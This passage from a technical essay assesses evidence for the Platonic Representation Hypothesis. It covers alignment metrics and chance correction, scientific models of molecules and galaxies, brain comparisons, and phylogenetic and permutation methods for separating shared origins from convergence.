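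### Many captions and newer language models

Most tests pair each picture with one caption, but a picture can have many correct descriptions, and a description can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each text prompt. The nearest-neighbour score fell as they added captions or pictures.

This decline in the score is weak evidence that the models disagree. If a picture has 11 captions, the ten nearest neighbours of any one caption may be the other ten captions for the same picture. The picture's ten nearest neighbours must be ten other pictures, so the overlap could be zero even if both models represented the data perfectly. Koepke and colleagues describe the decline as a limitation of the test, and the score stayed stable when they adjusted the number of neighbours to the density of the data.

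Koepke and colleagues' results for newer language models challenge a different part of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues extended the comparison to 55 language models and checked whether the older trend predicted the newer models' agreement scores. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the trend predicted those scores less accurately than guessing their average for every newer model. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

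Herbst and colleagues reply that the trend persists when captions are informative. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the models' agreement with DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 on Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI captions. The correlation on DOCCI was still 0.59 after they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length.

The two findings are compatible. Herbst and colleagues studied 21 models, both old and new, so the correlation can be positive overall even if agreement has levelled off among the newest. On DOCCI, they also found no significant correlation between agreement and scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Agreement with vision models seems to go with knowing more facts about ordinary things. A language model could acquire those facts from the world's structure or from people's descriptions of it, so the trend would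 not distinguish between the two explanations even if it continued indefinitely.

### Removing agreement that arises by chance

Larger models can also seem to agree more for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two. The first is width, the number of values in each representation. When there are many values and few test items, unrelated representations have many accidental similarities. For pure random noise with as many dimensions as items, CKA is about 0.5 instead of 0. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and items.

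The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance results will, on average, be higher than the highest of 50.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by finding out how high the score would be if the captions had nothing to do with the pictures:

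1. Compare every pair of layers using the correct captions, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compare every pair of layers again, and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 200.
5. Sort the 200 shuffled results together with the real one, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold τ. Only about 5% of the results lie above it.
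6. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1.

The formula for the last step is

corrected score = (real score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with any negative result set to 0. For example, a CKA score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. The CKA score was three times as high before the correction, but most of it was what shuffled captions could produce.

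Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85, so stronger language models still agree more with vision models about which items are neighbours. A version of CKA that emphasizes small distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models did not seem to agree about how far away those neighbours are.

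The correction removes only chance agreement, because shuffling the captions breaks every connection between a picture and its caption, whether that connection came from the world or from the writer's habits. Agreement from either source therefore remains after the correction.

Galton's problem can also affect the test items. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees fail if the items come in related groups, unless the shuffling preserves those groups. For example, if twenty pictures come from one series of football portraits with nearly identical captions, both models will group them together. An ordinary shuffle treats these as twenty independent matches, although they are closer to a single match.

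### Relations, distances and directions

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models share local neighbourhoods but not global structure. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that the measures being compared differ in two ways at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the effect of scale from that of distance, they needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

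They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network that connects every item without forming a loop. For n items it has n − 1 links, and the score is the proportion of links that appear in both models' trees. For the five animals in the first section, the kinship tree links dog–wolf, wolf–fox, fox–cat and cat–jellyfish. The household tree links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–fox and fox–jellyfish. The two trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5, where chance would give 0.4.

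After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of vision and language models had significantly similar trees, and the similarity generally increased with model size. Relational agreement therefore holds when the measure covers the whole collection. You and colleagues then gave each common link less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. The tree score kept 83% of its value with a mild penalty and 5.5% with a penalty a hundred times as strict. Under the stricter penalty, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for almost nothing. More importantly, the increase in agreement with model size also weakened as they tightened the penalty, for both the tree and the nearest-neighbour score.

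This is a good reply to Gröger and colleagues, but the tree is less global than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. That may be why the tree score and the nearest-neighbour score ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. The study by You and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures as Huh and colleagues, so its result doesn't count against the finding that agreement falls in collections of millions.

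Shang and colleagues instead compare directions. They standardise the representations, use some of the items to find the rotation that best aligns one model's space with the other's, and test it on the remaining items. The averages across their 44 models are below, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Models compared | Single items | Concepts (averages over many items) |
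|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| A vision model and a language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Untrained networks scored close to 0, so the rotation alone doesn't create the agreement. But a score of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, compared with about 25 degrees for 0.91, so a language model's directions match a vision model's only roughly.

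The directional measure does not overturn Koepke and colleagues' conclusion about details. Two items from a varied collection are usually very different, such as a dog and a bridge, so the average mostly reflects broad distinctions. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing items within one class might reveal structure that their overall average hides, and they did not test the nearest-neighbour score or CKA.

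### Teaching a text model which descriptions belong together

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, report that a small text model agreed with a vision model more than a much larger language model did. They trained the small model, which has 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on the texts that accompany 940 million web images. On the Wikipedia pictures, its nearest-neighbour score with the vision model DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than 600 times as large. If image–text agreement measured how well models understand the world, one would expect the larger model to score higher.

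The small model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns to give similar representations to paired inputs, in this case two descriptions of one scene, while another part of its objective prevents it from giving everything the same representation. The model could therefore learn to ignore a writer's choice of words and keep what the descriptions had in common.

Information about which descriptions belong together seems to have made the difference, because the texts themselves do not explain it. A next-word prediction model trained on the same collection scored only 0.111 after 900 million training samples, while the JEPA reached about the same score after 21.6 million. The pairing information comes from the pictures, so a text model can receive information about pictures through the way its training texts are paired, without processing any pixels.

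Balestriero and LeCun also prove that JEPAs trained separately on images and text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the pairs in both datasets connect the same scenes in the same proportions. The proof assumes an idealised world with a unique best solution. Like Huh and colleagues' derivation, it also assumes that both learners have a common source, which could be the world or a photographer's album.

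Another of their results better supports the world-driven explanation. They aligned the text model with a vision model using unpaired pictures and captions, relying only on the shape of each collection. The combined system put the correct class among its top five guesses for 64% of the pictures in a 100-class version of ImageNet, where chance would give 5%. Pairing each picture with its own caption therefore can't be the only source of agreement. The two collections must already have similar shapes, though people still chose both collections and the class names.

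### What text conveys about the senses

Colour is a good test of whether models recover physical structure or human perception of it, because the two differ in known ways. The wavelengths of visible light form a line from violet to red, but people see violet and red as fairly similar and arrange hues in a circle, with purple between the two. People also see yellow both when light has a single wavelength of about 580 nanometres and when it is a suitable mixture of red and green, and a writer would call both "yellow".

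In Huh and colleagues' colour experiment, the maps from language models and from pixels both resembled a chart of human colour perception. An ordinary digital photograph records each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, a system engineers designed around human eyes. Pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green light can therefore produce nearly the same pixel values, just as people call both "yellow". Pixels and words share no raw input, but both omit much of what human eyes can't distinguish. Agreement about colour between an image model and a text model may therefore reflect the influence of human vision on both, rather than independent confirmation from physics.

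Other research examines how much text conveys about the senses in general. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that people can acquire a concept from language alone as well as by seeing, tasting or handling things. They describe a study by Xu and colleagues as showing that language models can help to separate what each kind of experience contributes. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* sets out the reasoning for comparing a text-only model with one that has sensory input. If their concepts differ measurably, the two can't be equally good models of the human mind, and new human data should eventually show which is better. If they don't, there is little reason to think that sensory contact matters for those concepts.

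Researchers often ask people and language models to rate words on a scale, for example from 0 to 5 for how strongly a person experiences something through a particular sense. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites Xu and colleagues for evidence that language models may do poorly on such ratings when given words in isolation. We would expect this if text leaves out part of what people know through their senses. Such an omission would also help explain why image and text models agree more readily about broad categories than about visual details.

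The same paper cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. The model may have already picked up the relevant information from text and only needed to learn how to use the scale, or it may have learned something from the ratings that it had not learned from ordinary text. A model's ratings are also answers to questions, so they may not match the similarity structure of its internal representations.

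All of these comparisons use human judgments as the standard, so a model that scored perfectly would have recovered human perception. Text can also convey things people can't perceive, because they write down what their instruments detect. For example, nobody can see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to a flower, but a language model can learn that they exist from biologists' descriptions. A model that grouped flowers partly by those markings, without being asked about them, would be stronger evidence of physical structure, but neither the colour maps nor the sensory ratings test for that.

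## Whether models converge on data that do not come from human description

Atomic coordinates, telescope spectra and microscope images have no captions and are not snapshots of things people found interesting. If models trained on such data still develop similar representations, the habits of writers and photographers can't fully explain the similarity.

Human material can enter a comparison through the models' training data or through the test items. A model trained on Instagram posts still has a human-centred training set when researchers test it on galaxy images. The studies below differ in which of the two they changed.

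### Molecules as text and as coordinates

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The number of distinct trained models is a little lower, because the 59 include a random baseline and three language models that are each counted three times, with different prompts or inputs.

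More than half of the models take the positions of atoms and predict the energy of the arrangement. Others take a molecule as text, in a notation such as SMILES, which writes ethanol as CCO, a chain of two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom with the hydrogen left out. The protein models take either a protein's sequence of amino acids or its folded shape.

The main measure was CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts a pair of items only if both models place the second among the first's nearest neighbours. Edamadaka and colleagues mostly used 25 neighbours and 50,000 structures. They found strong agreement among models with the same type of input, and weaker but clear agreement between text models and coordinate models of small molecules. The text-coordinate scores were higher than the highest that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models, though scores from such different datasets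 are hard to compare.

The text and the coordinates contain much the same information, although no person wrote the text to describe the coordinates. SMILES records which atoms are bonded to which, and the test molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds largely determined the coordinates.

The agreement may also reflect something basic, such as atom counts. Two models that only counted atoms would agree perfectly with each other, but neither could distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether (COC), which contains the same atoms in a different order. General language models such as Qwen3, given SMILES text, agreed with the coordinate models about as well as specialised chemistry models did. They may have learned a lot of chemistry from the web, or this level of agreement may not require much.

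### Accuracy and shared databases

The materials models that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

Shared data could produce the same trend. The test structures came from OMat24, a database that UMA Medium had trained on. Other models trained on OMat24 had an advantage in the test and were also more likely to resemble UMA. But the trend also appeared within model families, including EqV2, whose models differed in size but had the same training data. This makes it less likely that the trend arises only because some models trained on OMat24 and others did not, although larger models may just have learned the shared database more thoroughly, including its quirks.

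The energies are also simulated, using density functional theory, a method for approximating how electrons behave. Of the 34 coordinate models, 30 learned from one or more of the same three databases, and Edamadaka and colleagues list the same approximation, PBE, for all 30. PBE tends to predict crystals that are slightly too large. Models that reproduce its energies will share that error, which will count as correct in the accuracy test.

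The most informative exception is MACE-OFF, which was trained on a different database of organic molecules, with energies computed using a different approximation. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, yet its representations were unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and they note that a leading model, Orb V3, does much better on a broader test. They may be right, but the argument from convergence depends on cases where accurate models with separate origins converge, and MACE-OFF did not converge with the others.

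They also used the similarity scores to draw a family tree of the models, using a method biologists apply to species. The tree grouped models mainly by training data, then by how they handle rotation, then by architecture. If the structure of matter were the main influence, one would not expect a tree built from similarity alone to show so much about how the models were made.

A design choice that models share can also reflect real physics, as with rotation. A molecule's energy stays the same when it rotates, and some architectures build this in. Versions of Orb V3 that learned it through a training penalty agreed strongly with those architectures, while versions without the penalty agreed weakly. Designers supplied the common feature, through either the architecture or the penalty, but they did so because physicists had good evidence for it.

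### Agreement about unfamiliar structures

The materials models had mostly trained on inorganic crystals. Edamadaka and colleagues also tested them on OMol25, a collection of molecules that are often large and far from their lowest-energy shapes. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, but by one measure they agreed with each other more than they had on familiar materials.

That measure, information imbalance, starts with each item's nearest neighbour in model A and finds where model B ranks it. For N items,

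Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

A value near 0 means that A's nearest neighbour is also close in B, and random ranking would give 1. If A's nearest neighbour ranks on average 1,000th out of 50,000 in B, the value is 0.04, which looks like excellent agreement even though that neighbour is far outside the 25 that CKNNA uses. The models could therefore agree more on the broad layout of the unfamiliar molecules while agreeing less on close neighbours.

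Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had defaulted to a similar representation that lacked important chemical information. Models with the same training data were most alike on familiar materials, whatever their architecture, while models with the same architecture were most alike on unfamiliar molecules. So a shared architecture can still produce agreement on data that no person described, and that agreement can be strongest on the least familiar data.

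They also found that different models need similar numbers of dimensions to represent the same collection, about five for small molecules and about ten for OMat24. This is weak evidence of convergence, because representations with the same number of dimensions can encode different information. For example, a map of towns and a chart of cars by price and weight both have two dimensions.

### Proteins and their ancestors

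Agreement between protein sequence models and protein structure models was nearly twice as strong as the best agreement between text models and coordinate models of small molecules. Earlier research suggests that large sequence models learn rules of protein folding, which would explain the stronger agreement.

However, none of the structure models was independent of sequence data. ESM3 and ProstT5 handle both sequences and structures, and ProteinMPNN and ESM-IF1 learn to predict a sequence from a structure.

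Galton's problem also applies to the proteins themselves. Proteins that descend from a common ancestral protein usually have similar sequences and shapes. A sequence model and a structure model that both grouped proteins by family would therefore have closely matching representations, even if neither had learned anything about why a chain of amino acids folds as it does. The families are real, so the match would still reflect something about the world, but it would reflect the history of life more than the physics of folding.

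### Galaxies in images and spectra

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on astronomical data. Most had been trained on everyday pictures, video or text. The exceptions were AstroPT, trained on galaxy images, and Specformer, trained on spectra (measurements of how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength).

The first test measured how well a simple linear formula could recover a galaxy's distance, mass and rate of star formation from each model's representation. Larger models generally did better, and models did not need training on galaxies to do well. From infrared images, the largest AstroPT accounted for 80% of the variation in mass, and V-JEPA 2, which had learned from everyday video, accounted for 81%.

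They then used the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours to compare images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on a ground-based telescope, with other observations of the same galaxies. The scores below are corrected for chance.

| Compared with HSC images | Galaxies | Range of scores | Chance level before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope | 1,670 | 0.070–0.159 | 0.006 |
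| Images from the Legacy Survey, also ground-based | 102,000 | 0.006–0.038 | 0.0001 |
| Spectra from the DESI survey | 18,600 | 0.005–0.014 | 0.0005 |

The rows can't be ranked, because the score falls as a collection grows. The first two rows compare a single model's responses to two images of each galaxy, which shows that the model is consistent but not that separate systems agree. Only the last row compares separate models, with Specformer processing the spectra.

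Borrell and colleagues emphasise that image models with no astronomical training agreed with Specformer at all. AstroPT is a better test of the role of human description, since neither it nor Specformer learned from everyday photographs or captions. Its two larger versions had the highest nearest-neighbour scores with Specformer, up to 0.014. Its CKA with Specformer was 0.44 to 0.46, while no other model exceeded 0.38. If human description caused the agreement between models, one would expect AstroPT and Specformer to agree least.

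Their agreement is less surprising than it sounds. A colour image records a galaxy's brightness in three wavelength bands, so its colours are a very coarse spectrum. Borrell and colleagues argue that a spectrum and an image have essentially no low-level statistics in common, but two models could agree fairly well just by grouping galaxies by colour. Colour is a real property that depends on a galaxy's stars, dust and distance, but sorting galaxies by colour doesn't require a deep understanding of them.

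### Whether better astronomical models agree more

Within most families, models whose representations contained more information about the galaxies also had more similar neighbourhoods. The correlation was 0.68 to 0.72, depending on the survey, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 across families. CKA mostly showed no such trend, which is consistent with Gröger and colleagues' finding that models share neighbourhoods more than an overall layout.

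These correlations exclude DINOv3, a family of vision models that behaved differently. Its smaller models, the students, were trained to imitate one large teacher model. From the smallest student to the largest, agreement with the teacher on infrared images rose from 0.28 to 0.41, while average agreement with models outside the family fell from 0.23 to 0.16. The larger students agreed less with outside models even though their representations contained at least as much information about the galaxies' physical properties.

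Borrell and colleagues had reasons to treat the DINOv3 models separately, but they did so after seeing the results. In an earlier test, agreement rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons with DINOv3 included, and in 51 of 69 without it. They treated the comparisons as independent, although the same models and galaxies appear in many of them, so the evidence for a trend is weaker than their statistics imply.

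They also tested whether physical information contributes to the agreement. For 21 pairs of models, they removed the directions in each representation that carried distance, mass and star formation. The nearest-neighbour score fell by 7% on average and CKA by 21%. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, CKA did not change and the nearest-neighbour score rose by 7%.

This is better evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that the models agree partly because they represent the same physical properties. But most of the agreement remained after the removal. The rise after removing random directions is also strange, since removing three directions out of hundreds should hardly change which galaxies are neighbours.

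### Patterns that come from the telescope

Telescope surveys, like collections of photographs, are selective samples. A distant galaxy looks faint, so a survey detects it only if it gives off a lot of light, which usually means that it is massive. Nearby galaxies appear in the survey whether they are massive or not. Distant galaxies in the catalogue are therefore more massive on average, even if mass and distance are unrelated among galaxies as a whole.

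Borrell and colleagues found this link in the models' representations and count it among the known relationships that the models capture, though they attribute it mainly to the detection limit. The link is a reason for caution in arguments about the structure of the world, because the models converge on a pattern that arises largely from what telescopes can detect.

Astronomers' choices also shaped the data in other ways. They selected DESI's targets from images in the Legacy Survey, which also supplied AstroPT's training data. Borrell and colleagues turned infrared measurements into red, green and blue pictures so that models trained on everyday images could process them. The masses and distances used as an external standard are good estimates, but they came from fitting theoretical templates to the galaxies' brightness in many bands, so they depend on both images and astronomers' theories.

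### Everyday, satellite and cellular images

Bosch and colleagues predict that networks with less human-centred training will fall outside the cluster around human brains. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, had already run an experiment that bears on this. They trained three copies of the same DINOv3 network from scratch, without labels, on 10 million images each:

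- everyday pictures from Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet
- satellite images of the ground
- microscope images of cells with fluorescent markers

They then compared the networks with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. Eight people had fMRI scans, and four had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and gives much better timing than fMRI. The encoding score is the correlation between recorded brain activity and what a linear formula predicts from the network. The spatial score measures whether later layers of the network match brain regions further from V1, and the temporal score measures whether they match later brain responses.

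Training raised all three scores for every type of image, but the network trained on everyday pictures scored highest on all three (p < 0.001). It had an advantage in both V1 and part of the prefrontal cortex. The other two networks partly converged with early visual areas.

Raugel and colleagues plot the differences between image types but don't state their sizes, and a small p-value shows only that a difference is reliable. For scale, they found that training the largest DINOv3 on 1.7 billion everyday images raised its average encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09. Among smaller versions, increasing the size from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the score from 0.096 to 0.107. A later version of the study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, reports that the findings generalise across seven more models.

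This is good evidence that training on human-centred pictures makes a network more like a human brain, because the three networks had the same architecture, objective and number of training images. But the test pictures were everyday photographs too, so the satellite and cell networks may have scored lower partly because the material was unfamiliar, as large molecules were for the materials models. The experiment also compared each network only with brains, so it doesn't show how much the three networks agreed with one another.

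The result is compatible with realism, since a network trained only on images of fields and rooftops has had no chance to learn the structure of faces. The similarities between the satellite and cell networks and early visual areas can't have come from everyday photographs. They may come from edges and textures, which occur in almost any image, or from the design of the network. The networks that learned from a simulated rodent's view also agreed most in their early layers.

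Training on everyday images seems to prepare a network fairly well for satellite images. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model trained on web images as very competitive on satellite tasks. However, models can perform similarly on a task without having similar representations, as the comparisons of ImageNet models showed.

### What people still contribute

Removing captions and everyday photographs leaves other shared sources in place.

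| Comparison | Shared sources that remain |
|---|---|
| Materials models with one another | three databases, one approximation for energies, built-in symmetries |
| Text and coordinate models of molecules | chemists' notation, the same information in both inputs |
| Sequence and structure models of proteins | sequences in every model's training, common ancestry of the proteins |
| AstroPT and Specformer | overlapping choice of galaxies, colour as a coarse spectrum, transformer architecture |
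| Satellite and cell networks with human brains | the images' human-chosen instruments and markers, a network design developed on everyday pictures |

The cell images show how human categories can shape data that contain no words. Biologists choose fluorescent markers that light up the parts of a cell they already recognise, such as the nucleus and the mitochondria. A network that learns to distinguish these parts has learned from real cells, but people decided which differences the images would show.

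Even so, these sources don't contain words for categories, such as "ship", as captions can. For a galaxy's spectrum, astronomers chose where to point the instrument and which wavelengths to record, but the galaxy determined the reading. Selection can still create a false pattern, as the detection limit does, though in fewer ways than a writer can.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a shared source would have made AstroPT and Specformer agree anyway. By the earlier odds calculation, their agreement can then multiply the odds by at most 5, compared with 2 for captions, where the assumed chance was one in two. The one in five is a guess, and the chance is probably higher for the materials models because they share so much data. But what people write or photograph can't easily explain agreement between a model of galaxy images and a model of spectra, so human description can't be necessary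 for convergence.

Human description may still be responsible for much of the agreement between models about everyday things. The scientific models agree about physical properties that instruments can check, such as which atoms a molecule contains or how red a galaxy is, and most of these properties vary continuously. A division between dogs and wolves, or between furniture and tools, is a different kind of claim about the world, and agreement about the colour of galaxies gives it very little support.

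## Tests that would separate the explanations

Existing animals and models make poor test cases because those exposed to the same world usually also share an origin and have similar needs. Better tests would either correct for the shared origin or change one factor (the world, the origin or the needs) while keeping the other two fixed.

### Counting evolutionary changes instead of species

In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed independent contrasts, a method that avoids counting inherited similarity more than once by comparing evolutionary changes instead of species.

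Suppose a biologist studies four species of bird. A and B split a million years ago, as did C and D, and the lineages leading to the two pairs split ten million years ago. The biologist scores how much fruit each species eats and how sharply it distinguishes red from orange.

| Species | Fruit in diet | Sharpness of the red boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 9 |

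Across the four species the correlation is 0.97, and an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.03, so eating fruit seems to go with having a category for red.

Felsenstein's method replaces the four species' scores with three differences: A minus B, C minus D, and the average of A and B minus the average of C and D. It assumes that traits drift at random, so larger differences build up over longer periods, and it divides each difference by the square root of the time over which it could have arisen. Two sister species are separated by two branches of one million years each, so their difference is divided by √2. The two pairs are separated by two branches of nine million years each, plus half a million years per branch because the ancestors' scores are only estimates, so their difference is divided by √19.

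| Contrast | Fruit in diet | Sharpness of the red boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| C − D | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average of A and B − average of C and D | −1.84 | −1.84 |

The correlation between the contrasts is 0.54, with a p-value of 0.46. It is measured from zero because the direction of each subtraction is arbitrary. Only the contrast between the two pairs links fruit with a sharper boundary, and the two more recent contrasts go slightly the other way. The four species therefore provide only one evolutionary change that supports the link, and it covers a single period of evolution in which the two ancestors could have come to differ in diet, eyesight, habitat and much else.

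The method of independent contrasts cannot test a category that every species shares, because all the contrasts in that category are zero. Biologists would have to study species whose surroundings differ and check whether their categories differ accordingly. A correlation that remains after correcting for shared ancestry might still come from the animals' needs, since a bird that eats fruit has a reason to notice red. The correction also would not detect whether separate lineages had reused the same inherited gene, such as Pax-6.

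### Family trees of language models

Researchers have begun to draw family trees for AI models too. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a measure from population genetics. They treat a language model as a population, a prompt as a gene, and each way of continuing the prompt as a variant of that gene. Let P₁(a|g) and P₂(a|g) be the probabilities that two models continue prompt g with text a. The similarity of the models is

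S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum covers all prompts and continuations, and the distance between the models is −log S. For example, if one model continues a prompt with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, and another uses each half the time, S is 0.86 and the distance is 0.15.

Yax and colleagues found that 128 prompts with 32 answers to each were enough for a reasonable estimate of the distances between models. They then used a standard algorithm to turn the distances into a tree. They tested the method on five descendants of the Mistral model whose history their creators had disclosed. It recovered the correct tree from prompts about mathematics, but with prompts about code it got the branches right and put the root in the wrong place.

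Yax and colleagues then applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. It mostly grouped them by family, but it mixed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models together, even though none of these descends from another. The researchers point out that each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl, so shared data can look like shared ancestry.

The larger difficulty is that such a tree is built from the models' behaviour. If two models give the same answers because both have learned the same facts, the tree will place them close together, and a correction based on it would remove that agreement as if it were inherited. The tree has to be built from something else, such as the models' weights or their developers' records. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tries to reconstruct trees from weights alone, though only among models that share an architecture and have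 one parent each.

Developers' records of model ancestry are incomplete. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, have a documented parent model.

The available records suggest that models don't change in the way Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts assumes. If two models drift at random from the same parent, each should resemble the parent more than the other model, because two sets of changes separate the siblings. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and found that siblings were more alike than parent and child, which suggests that developers tend to change models in the same direction. Felsenstein's method would count such a shared trend as many separate changes.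 Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of the models, such as their licences, languages and tasks, so the pattern may not hold for representations.

*LLM DNA* (2025), which also built a tree of models from their behaviour, found that the Qwen and Gemma families changed faster than the Llama family. The time between two releases is therefore a poor guide to how different the models should be.

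### Models with several ancestors

Laufer and colleagues got trees only by leaving out merges, which combine the weights of several models. Biologists have a similar problem with hybrid species and with genes that pass between lineages. *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (2026) describes how biologists increasingly use networks, in which branches can rejoin, because a tree can't fully represent such histories.

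Training data create the same problem even without merges. Suppose model A learns only from web pages, C only from books, and B from equal amounts of both. If the two sources are unrelated and each model is a mixture of its sources, the expected covariance between two models is the sum of the products of their shares in each source. That gives 0.5 for A and B and for B and C, but 0 for A and C.

No family tree can produce those three numbers. On a tree, the covariance between two species measures how much history they shared before they split. Each species has a single line of ancestors, so if B shared the first half of its history with both A and C, then A and C must have shared that half with each other.

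Independent contrasts is a special case of generalised least squares, which takes the table of expected covariances directly and so doesn't need a tree. Researchers could fill in the table if companies published the mixture of sources each model was trained on.

A cruder option is to estimate a separate average for each family of models. Linguists do this with language families, but *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that it captures only part of the problem because it ignores the structure within a family and assumes that members of every family depend on one another equally. For AI, it would also treat models from different companies as unrelated even if they were trained on the same web pages.

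### Regressing similarity on what models share

Instead of reconstructing a history, researchers can ask which shared features predict that two models will agree. For models i and j, the regression could be

Sᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Dᵢⱼ + β₂Aᵢⱼ + β₃Oᵢⱼ + β₄Cᵢⱼ + uᵢ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where

- S is the similarity of their representations
- D is the share of their training data that overlaps
- A is 1 if they have the same architecture and 0 otherwise
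- O is 1 if they have the same objective and 0 otherwise
- C is the capability of the weaker model
- uᵢ and uⱼ are the two models' general tendencies to agree with others, and e is what remains.

If a shared origin drives convergence, β₁ and β₂ should be large. If similar demands drive it, β₃ should be large. Under the world-driven explanation, β₄ should be large, and capable models should agree substantially even when D, A and O are all zero.

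Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, fitted a similar regression to the 435 pairs formed by 30 representations from 24 models. Two models agreed more when the smaller of their training sets was larger and when the older model was more recent. Bangachev and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more data make representations less noisy and bring them closer to a common truth.

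But their regression included the amount of training data and not the overlap. If two companies each collect a random half of the web, half of each company's pages are also in the other's collection, and if each collects 90%, that share rises to 90%. Models trained on more data will therefore usually share more of it, so the regression can't separate the effect of amount on their agreement from the effect of overlap.

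Tests also need to account for architecture. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision models clustered by architectural family, such as ConvNeXt or ResNet, and agreed much less with models from other families.

### Why 435 pairs are not 435 observations

Each of the 30 representations appears in 29 pairs. If one of them is unusual, all 29 of its scores will be low, and an ordinary significance test will treat one oddity as 29 separate findings. This can produce many false positives. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (Dekker and Krause, 2026) reports that, in simulated networks where the outcome was a count, tests based on the normal distribution detected nonexistent effects in up to 96% of runs.

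A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the models instead of the pairs. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (Desmarais and Cranmer, 2017) describes the basic version, in which the researcher repeatedly shuffles the names on one table, moving each model's row and column together, and recalculates the result each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles with a result at least as large as the real one.

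In an invented example, models P and Q learned from the same web pages, and models R and S learned from the same books.

| Pair | Same data | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | yes | 0.8 |
| R and S | yes | 0.7 |
| P and R | no | 0.4 |
| P and S | no | 0.5 |
| Q and R | no | 0.3 |
| Q and S | no | 0.4 |

Pairs with the same data average 0.75 and the others average 0.40, a difference of 0.35. An ordinary t-test treats the six pairs as independent and gives a p-value of 0.007.

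There are 24 ways to shuffle four names but only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so each division arises from eight shuffles. The real division gives a difference of 0.35, and the other two each give −0.175. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or one in three. With two equal groups, the researcher would need at least eight models to get a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference was.

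The full regression needs a more careful shuffle. Models with overlapping data often have similar architectures as well, and shuffling the table of data overlap would break that link. Desmarais and Cranmer describe a procedure called double semi-partialling, which deals with this problem:

1. Use the other predictors to predict the data overlap of each pair, and keep the part they fail to predict.
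2. Fit the full regression with this leftover part in place of the overlap. Divide its coefficient by the standard error.
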